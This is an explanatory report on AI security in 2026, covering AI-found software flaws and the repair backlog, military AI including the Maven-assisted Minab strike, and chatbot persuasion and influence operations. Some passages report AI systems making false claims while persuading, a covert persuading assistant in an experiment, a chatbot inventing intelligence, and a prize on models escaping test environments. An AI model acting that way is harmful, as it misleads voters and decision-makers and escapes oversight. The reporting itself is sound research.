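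The number of flaws that attackers exploit has probably risen, but by much less than the rough doubling implied by a stable share of a doubled CVE total. VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in 2025 (194) and 2024 (196). Google's narrower count grew more, with 141 exploited flaws in eight months against 127 in all of 2025.

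Defenders also have less time. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the company's list of exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to study published fixes and target organisations that haven't installed them. If so, publishing a fix may increase the danger to organisations that don't install it quickly.

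### Project Glasswing

The best public data on what happens after AI finds a flaw come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. It gave selected companies and open-source groups access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had not released generally. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse, and reports flaws to the maintainers who look after each program. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

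| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without outside review, so the rows don't form a simple sequence. Anthropic's count of confirmed flaws also includes duplicates.

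Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a cryptographic fingerprint of the details. When Anthropic later publishes the details, outsiders can check that it hasn't changed them, but until then they can't tell whether the flaw is real. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the company was asking people to trust it and that almost none of the flaws had a patch.

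Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's breakdown of the ledger's 7,349 entries. Of these, 217 are marked as fixed, 4,866 have gone to maintainers but aren't marked as fixed, and 193 haven't gone out yet. Another 1,654 are duplicates, and Anthropic withdrew the remaining 419.

According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), the count of 629 repaired flaws includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, but only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. Maintainers have repaired 12% of the flaws reported to them if the first count is used, and 4% if the second is used. The first count is the better measure of repairs.

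The trend also depends on which figure is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticises Anthropic for adding just 15 fixes since September, counting only flaws with the ledger's "fixed" status. The wider count of patches was 421 in September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and rose by 208 in about two months. But the number of flaws reported to maintainers more than doubled over the same period, so the backlog still grew.

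### Why repair has become the limit

After a possible flaw is found, someone has to reproduce it, decide whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, write a change that removes the flaw without breaking anything else, and test and release the new version. Users then have to install it. The delay begins with human review, before anyone writes a patch. Anthropic calls this review "the rate limiting step", and outside firms had reviewed only 17% of its candidate flaws by November.

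Anthropic has tried to reduce the wait by letting maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. It has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them. This moves much of the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still needed a decision.

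That is far worse than the 94.2% of findings that outside firms confirmed, but the two rates measure different things. The firms' rate covers only the findings they reviewed, and it counts a real bug as valid even if the maintainer has good reason not to fix it. Garrity also found that, among findings with both ratings, Anthropic's Claude models rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Some of the unrepaired findings may not deserve urgent attention, so a low repair rate doesn't prove that maintainers are neglecting them.

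In a passage reposted on longform.social, Anthropic said that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor and moderate flaws in public so that more volunteers can help. Anthropic, by contrast, plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for its most serious findings in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

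The software would be unsafe even if Anthropic hadn't found the flaws, because other people can find them too. Garrity identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

AI can also repair software. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, teams built systems that found and patched flaws without human help. DARPA reported that in the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. This is strong evidence that automated repair can work, but a competition doesn't test how a patch affects software in the years after a maintainer accepts it.

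Careful reporting also helps get flaws fixed. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search that checks each finding and gathers evidence before contacting a maintainer. He reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The figure is self-reported and the sample is small, but it suggests that volunteers will repair flaws when someone else has checked them.

### Who pays, and for what

Companies rarely report spending on AI security as a separate item, so there is no official total. The announced sums below pay for very different things.

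| Who pays | Sum | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| F5, a network company | $180m for the start-up CalypsoAI, 2025 | A commercial product that protects AI systems |
| Investors in Irregular, a security start-up | $80m, 2025 | Tests and defences for advanced models, partly safety research |
| DARPA | $29.5m in prizes for the AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–25 | Research on repairing ordinary software |
| Anthropic | Up to $100m in usage credits and $4m in donations for Glasswing, 2026 | Security of ordinary software |
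| OpenAI | $1bn of subsidised products, training and support | Mostly ordinary cybersecurity |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | A prize of $5m–$20m, 2026 | Inspections between AI companies, a form of safety work |

Adding these sums would be a mistake. F5's $180m went to CalypsoAI's owners and isn't a yearly security budget. Irregular's investors expect a return, though its tests may also help prevent catastrophic misuse. Credits and subsidised products, like NVIDIA's donated computing time, can cost the company less than their stated value and introduce future customers to its models. Only the $4m in Anthropic's Glasswing commitment is cash for open-source security groups, which could use it to pay people to review and repair code.

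Philanthropy pays for some work with no obvious commercial buyer. An inspection prize listed on Manifund would reward AI companies that check one another, under independent supervision, for dangers such as leaks and models escaping from test environments. Halcyon Futures offers up to $3m to start a non-profit in AI safety, cybersecurity or biosecurity. The OpenAI Foundation and Coefficient Giving also fund security work, but their published totals don't show how much they spend on it.

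### Private protection and shared harm

A company that buys a filter for its own AI system gets most of the benefit, so sellers can find customers. A repair to shared software is different. Suppose it costs £50,000 and would save each of 1,000 companies £500. Together they would gain £500,000, but no single company would pay £50,000 to save £500. In general, this happens when

*b* < *c* < *n* × *b*,

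where *b* is each company's benefit, *c* is the cost and *n* is the number of companies. They could share the cost at £50 each, but any one of them could refuse to pay and still use the repaired software. Economists call such a repair a public good, because nobody can be shut out of it and one user's benefit doesn't reduce another's.

Some security work benefits both the developer and the public. If thieves steal a model's weights, the developer loses a valuable asset, so it has a strong reason to guard them. But if the thieves use the model to attack hospitals, most of the harm falls on other people. A developer that considers only its own loss will therefore spend less on security than the total harm would justify.

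Open-source software is an obvious objection to this theory. The theory seems to predict that people would leave the work to others, yet thousands of people, many of them unpaid, write and maintain programs that anyone can use for free. They have other rewards, such as a program they need themselves, an interesting problem or a good reputation. Sorting through dozens of doubtful bug reports offers much less of this. So volunteers can supply a public good for decades and still be unable to do more when AI suddenly multiplies the work. Paying maintainers doesn't immediately solve the problem either. Stenberg has worked on curl as a paid job for years, and the project still had to change its rules because of the reports.

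Companies that own their code have coped better than volunteers. Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, included more than five times its usual number of patches in one release, according to Anthropic. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Oracle fixed a record 1,449 flaws in its July update. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, compared with 629 known patches in open-source projects. SecurityPal (2026) draws the same contrast.

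This fits the public-goods explanation but doesn't prove it. An internal "issue" may be much smaller than a software vulnerability, and a company's engineers know their own code and can change it without negotiating with outsiders. Anthropic also pays to search for flaws in software that its competitors use. It depends on much of that software too, so the benefit to Anthropic may justify the cost, and the project also advertises its models. But these motives give it more reason to find flaws than to help volunteers fix them.

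## Where does military AI fit, and who works on its safety?

The phrase "military security" combines three separate questions: whether military AI works reliably, whether armed forces use it lawfully and humanely, and whether rivalry over it makes war more likely. The first is an accident problem, much like those engineers face with cars or medical software. Civilian AI rules and research mostly leave it out, so defence ministries, their contractors and a few outside experts do the work.

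| Question | Kind of risk | What can go wrong | Who mainly works on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work reliably? | Accident | Air-defence software mistakes a friendly jet for a missile | Weapons testers, engineers, defence research agencies |
| Do people use it lawfully and humanely? | Misuse, or negligence | An army bombs a building without checking what it is | Military lawyers, the Red Cross, human rights groups |
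| Does rivalry make war more likely? | Structural | Two states let machines fire faster because each fears the other will | Diplomats, arms control researchers |

A drone that always hits the target its operator chooses is reliable, but the operator may choose a crowded market. Even if the drone hits only military targets, it may frighten a neighbouring state into building similar drones.

A single failure can also raise more than one of the questions. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes an American special operations analyst whose chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear weapon parts on a Chinese-flagged ship. American forces nearly boarded the ship. This ordinary chatbot error could have led to a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

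### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Reliability problems in automated weapons are much older than chatbots. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The jet did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft.

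A British inquiry found that the software's criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radar missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. It also criticised the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. On 2 April another Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. Its largely automatic mode suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft therefore had millions of chances to meet, and even a very rare error was likely to happen at some point. If *n* is the number of encounters and *p* the chance of a fatal error in each, then

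expected fatal errors = *n* × *p*.

With a one-in-a-million chance of error per encounter, three million encounters would produce three errors on average. A trial with 1,000 encounters would almost certainly reveal no errors. The board recommended giving operators more control.

The Patriot missile system used hand-written rules, not machine learning. But it faced conditions it wasn't designed for, and people couldn't check its output in time. Researchers studying AI accidents in 2016 would have recognised both problems.

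### Why civilian AI safety leaves this area out

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The reasons given in the preamble are that member states are responsible for their own national security and that international law is the better framework for rules on lethal force. The exemption depends on use, so if a company sells the same image-recognition program to an army and a police force, the exemption doesn't cover the sale to the police.

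A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions provides something like a safety check by requiring the states that joined it to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. But states carry out these reviews themselves and seldom publish them, and the United States never ratified the treaty. No outside regulator can demand test results for a weapon the way one can for a medical device.

Secrecy also keeps civilian researchers away from military AI. A university team can't download targeting data or an army's accident reports the way it can download a public dataset of hospital scans. This may be one reason military AI had no category of its own in Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers. Secrecy also makes it harder for armed forces to learn from one another's accidents.

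AI companies' safety frameworks also leave out military AI. They are usually triggered by risks such as help with biological weapons or hacking, not by an army using a model to plan conventional missile strikes. A company can therefore follow its framework fully without testing whether an intelligence officer can rely on its model's summaries.

AI companies have separate usage policies that determine what customers may do, and some have relaxed theirs. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use in January 2024. Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025.

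### The American rule on autonomy in weapons

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

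The directive also requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship from a sudden mass attack. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

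The wording gives commanders flexibility, but "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. It could mean that a person approves every target, or that a person approves only the area and time within which a drone chooses its own. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions the Pentagon was still using needed an update, because people could not agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

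The definitions may soon matter more. In the autumn Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. The command is meant to begin operating by October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Money for drones and money for testing

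The Pentagon requested $75bn for drones and defences against them for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), $54.6bn of this was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that received $225.9m the year before. That is an increase of more than 24,000% (DefenseScoop, 2026).

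That percentage greatly exaggerates the growth in spending on drones. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines "all unmanned efforts", including purchases, maintenance and training, which other offices previously paid for. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4bn for autonomy across the armed forces. If the two figures cover roughly the same things, the request grew about fourfold, not 240-fold.

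It is also still a request. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in April that most of the money depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority of the Senate pass a budget bill. By June, senators who write the defence budget doubted there would be another such bill, according to *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69bn of the one-time spending the government requested into the regular budget. That sum also covers missile defence and other programmes, so it doesn't show how much DAWG will get.

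DAWG replaced Replicator, a project to supply large numbers of drones quickly. Replicator had struggled to meet its targets and had a series of test failures. DroneXL (2026) describes the change as turning a test-and-evaluation office into a "procurement engine".

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is the main independent check on American weapons. It oversees realistic trials of all major weapons, with or without AI, and reports to Congress as well as to the Pentagon. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He argued that the office did redundant work and that the change would save more than $300m a year. The Pentagon had requested roughly $350m for the office in fiscal 2025, less than 1% of the later request for DAWG.

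The cut removed about half of the people whose job is to tell Congress when a weapon doesn't work, just before the Pentagon asked for far more money to buy autonomous weapons. The army, navy and air force have their own testers, so the cut didn't halve American weapons testing. Those testers are more numerous, but they answer to the services that want the weapons.

DARPA pays for more experimental work on reliability, sometimes called assurance because it aims to provide evidence that a system will behave as intended:

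- **Assured Autonomy** developed ways to keep checking systems that continue to learn after release.
- **GARD** studied defences against inputs that deceive image recognition and other AI.
- **ASIMOV** is developing ways to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and whether an autonomous system is ready for it.
- **SABER** builds teams that attack battlefield AI in order to find its weaknesses.

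Universities can also apply to AI Forge, the joint programme with the National Science Foundation. Outside government, the field consists mainly of a few think tanks, university centres, humanitarian organisations and campaign groups, which work mostly on law, policy and arms control. Nobody publishes figures for their combined budget or staff.

The share of military AI spending that goes to safety can't be calculated from public figures. A contract to build a drone may include its testing without giving a separate price. Many drones are remotely controlled and use little AI, while some important AI, such as software for choosing targets, isn't in the drone budget. Other programmes are classified. So comparing $54.6bn with the testing office's budget only shows the size of a large purchase relative to one of the bodies that check purchases.

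### Maven and the school in Minab

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to have software pick out objects in drone video. Palantir builds the project's successor, the Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to attack each target and suggested which munitions to use.

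O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with Maven's help. On the first day, an American strike hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

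President Trump said in March that he believed Iran was responsible. But an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the American military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by 26 November, so the accounts below come from mostly anonymous officials and from companies with a stake in the matter.

There is wide agreement that the first mistake was in American databases, which listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although new walls and entrances had separated the school from the base by about 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main targeting database. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

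The sources disagree about the part AI played after that. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials blamed the people who compile target lists years in advance. According to this account, the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and a simple internet search or an automated comparison of satellite images could have prevented the disaster.

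In September Bloomberg published a different account, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's review. As Torpey summarises it, Maven took in the outdated record and recommended the site for the first day of the war. Some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. The pace of the attack left less time for further checks.

The Pentagon had also cut its specialists in preventing civilian harm by about 90% over several years, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command, which ran the war, fell from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site before the launch.

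Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that rechecks intelligence and flags inconsistencies, which has reportedly caught some errors. This supports Albergotti's point that software could have helped, and suggests that Maven lacked a check some of its users assumed it had.

Reports also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was part of Maven at the time. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported that it "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest. According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike.

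The two main accounts can both be largely true. People failed to update the record, the software passed on the outdated information, and other people approved the target without finding the error. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision, but human review only works if the reviewer has the time and information to reject a bad recommendation.

Figures from Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, give an idea of the time available. He said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, as Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports. With eight-hour days and five-day weeks, the old method allowed

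50 × 10 × 8 / 1,000 = 4 hours of work per strike.

The new one allows 4 × 3,600 / 1,000 = 14.4 seconds. Sankar was promoting his product, and other staff may spend longer on legal and intelligence checks. If they don't, nobody has time to study a building's history.

Minab also raises the question of lawful use. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and that its failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". A senior American official replied that the United States does not target civilians.

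### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over the terms of Claude's use while the armed forces were already using it. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

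Governments and AI developers both have reasonable concerns. An army doesn't want a supplier that can change or restrict its software during a war, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how to defend a country. But a developer may know where its product is unreliable, and a military that accepts no limits on how it uses the product can ignore that knowledge.

So far, the dispute has changed who supplies the Pentagon's AI models more than how the Pentagon uses them. Sankar said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and others without affecting operations. He has an interest in saying so, because Palantir sells the ability to switch models. The replacements include open-weight models, which customers can run on their own computers without the developer's supervision.

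### The agreement in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "international instrument" on these weapons, but left open whether it will be legally binding.

Some governments objected to the word "negotiate", so the final text uses "elaborate" instead, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. Most governments taking part thought that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

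Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports widespread support for a treaty, though JURIST says some of the 98 are merely open to negotiating one. The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and campaigners called the agreement "watered-down". An agreed subject and a deadline are real progress for a body in which any member can block a decision. But the same consensus rule will apply in 2028, so opponents of a binding treaty have given up very little.

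Even a strong treaty might not have covered the strike on Minab, the best-documented recent disaster involving military AI. The rules under discussion mostly concern autonomous weapons, which the UN describes as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. At Minab, people apparently approved the strike by accepting a recommendation too easily.

### Should safety researchers work with armed forces?

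Supporters argue that armed forces will use AI whether or not safety researchers help, and that civilians will suffer if it works badly. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". Someone working inside can ask for those features, but if independent specialists stay away, the remaining advice comes mostly from contractors paid to deliver weapons.

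Opponents reply that safety work also makes weapons easier to use. Suppose better software cuts the rate of mistaken strikes from 5% to 1%, but lets an army carry out 1,000 strikes instead of 100. Mistaken strikes then double from five to ten. Researchers may also give a weapon a good reputation while having no say over its use. Some object on principle to helping anyone kill more efficiently and would rather campaign for a ban.

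Each side can cite Maven in its support. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested the company's work on it, and Google let the contract expire. Those employees no longer had to help build a system they opposed, but the project continued with other companies, and its successor became central to a war.

Working with the military is easiest to defend when researchers test systems and can report failures to someone with the power to delay or reject those systems. Improving a targeting program under a contract without such a channel is harder to justify on safety grounds. Expertise alone is not enough. The Pentagon employed civilian-harm specialists in February 2026, but none of them saw the Minab target before the missiles were launched.

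## What has happened to work on misinformation and election integrity?

Since 2024 the American government has closed or cut several teams that tracked foreign propaganda or helped protect elections, and the best-known university centre on the subject has wound down. Over the same period, researchers have found that chatbots are good at persuading people who agree to discuss politics with them, but nobody has shown that AI content changed the result of a national election.

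### What the terms cover

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it knows that. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads knowing it is false. If a foreign agency invents a story about stolen ballots, the story is disinformation, but someone who believes it and shares it is spreading misinformation.

Election integrity means that eligible people can vote and that officials count the votes correctly. This depends on voting machines, voter lists and the safety of election officials, as well as on information.

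| Area | How AI can do harm | How AI can help |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | A chatbot invents a rule about postal votes | A chatbot corrects a rumour about postal votes |
| Disinformation | An agency uses AI to write articles under made-up names | Software finds accounts that one group controls |
| Voting systems | An attacker uses AI to find a flaw in a registration website | Officials use AI to find and fix the flaw first |
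| Voter lists | Matching software confuses two people with the same name | The same software finds real duplicates |
| Election officials | A caller with a cloned voice gives poll workers false orders | A filter picks out threats that need a police response |

Misinformation and election integrity affect each other. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that officials increasingly face threats of violence because of false claims about elections. But the remedies differ. Few people object to repairing a voter database, while an official who calls a political claim false can expect opposition. The American cuts affected both kinds of work, partly because the same agencies did both.

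### The elections of 2024

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6m fine and criminal charges, though a jury acquitted him of the charges in 2025.

In February 2024, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an accord on election deepfakes (realistic AI fakes of real people) at the Munich Security Conference. They promised to develop ways to detect and trace deceptive AI content about candidates and voting, to respond when it appeared on their services, and to tell the public what they were doing. The accord was voluntary, had no penalties, didn't ban deepfakes and applied only to that year's elections.

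The expected flood of fakes didn't come. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan identified the purpose of each case in a worldwide collection by the magazine Wired and estimated what similar content would have cost without AI. Schneier quotes their main findings in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, which are that half of the uses weren't deceptive and that content similar to the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. In one non-deceptive use, a candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters.

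Other findings were similar. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found only 27 pieces of AI content that went viral during European elections that year, and they mostly reached people who already agreed with them, according to Vice. In the United States, AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories of the autumn, which concerned immigrants eating pets and the government's response to hurricanes.

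These studies count only fakes that journalists or researchers noticed, so they miss most of what people send each other privately, and they don't measure whether any fake changed anyone's vote. The closest case to a changed result was in Romania, where the constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 and mentioned the opaque use of digital technology and AI. But the court objected to unfair conditions and didn't estimate how many votes had changed.

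### What the persuasion experiments found

In December 2025 the journals Science and Nature published two large studies of a different danger, chatbots that argue with voters one at a time. The Science study first appeared as a preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 AI models and rated the statement again. For most of them, the model had instructions to change their mind. The researchers calculated

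effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group.

A conversation of about nine minutes had an average effect of about 9 points. Chats were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written AI message, and 36% to 42% of the effect of chats with GPT-4o remained a month later. The researchers estimated that combining the most effective model, training and instructions could raise the effect to 16 points, or 26 among people who had disagreed at the start.

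Tailoring AI messages to voters' personal details added less than one point to their persuasive effect, although many people fear this use of AI. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked much better, but it also made them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under this instruction, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

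The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A campaign could therefore ask for an honest, fact-filled chatbot and still spread misinformation by accident.

The Nature study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), dealt with candidates, about whom people usually have firmer views. It reports experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Over 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that political advertising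 usually has a smaller effect.

The effects on stated voting plans were larger outside the United States:

| Election | Chatbot's candidate | More people said they would vote for that candidate than after a chat with the rival's bot |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 percentage points |
| United States, 2024 | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Poilievre | 9.8 |
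| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These are survey answers, not votes. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and no rival campaign was arguing back. In all three countries, chatbots supporting the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though they were instructed to be truthful.

AI can also beat skilled people at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the topics and prepare in advance. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed,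 it only tied with coached debaters. AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say in the time available.

### From a conversation to an election result

All these researchers paid people to take part in a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

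The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that if the question had been on a ballot, the hidden campaign would have shifted about 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%. The 1% estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks only a third of the target group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Even then, 40% never saw one. But this explains only part of the gap. If the hidden campaign affected only the 60% who saw a mention, its effect on them was

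0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057,

which is still less than a sixth of the effect of an open conversation. A passing remark is evidently much weaker than an argument.

The result is reassuring about a company that secretly adjusts its chatbot, at least on one little-discussed policy, but less so about a campaign that persuades people to chat openly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that short conversations with a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect on action was greatest among people who already agreed with the cause, so a chatbot could affect an election by getting supporters to vote, even if it changed nobody's mind.

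How much it matters depends on how many people it reaches:

change in vote share = share of voters reached × effect on each.

If a campaign gets 1% of voters to talk to a chatbot and this raises its candidate's support among them by two percentage points, roughly the American result, the candidate's total vote share rises by 0.02 points. In a state with six million voters, that is 1,200 votes. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, so an effect of this size could decide a very close race. In most races it would make no difference, and the other side can use chatbots too.

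### Russian and Iranian operations

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines a covert influence operation as a deceptive attempt to manipulate opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. The deception can be only about the source, so an operation may publish true statements under a false name.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two such operations. A Russian group ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they worked for. The group also released fake audio of a Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians, and of a Bolivian water company employee claiming that the government would cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this.

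OpenAI rates the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6, and few rise above 2. It gave a Russian operation a 5, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026). An Iranian operation got a 4 for placing almost 100 articles by seven invented journalists in about a dozen outlets, though readers seldom reacted to the articles.

AI mattered more to the Iranian group than to the Russian one. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and made only a minority of their fake material with AI. Some of the reports took credit for events the group hadn't caused. The Iranians used AI to pitch and polish their articles, and Darren Linvill, who studies such operations at Clemson University, thinks they would have struggled to get published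 a few years ago.

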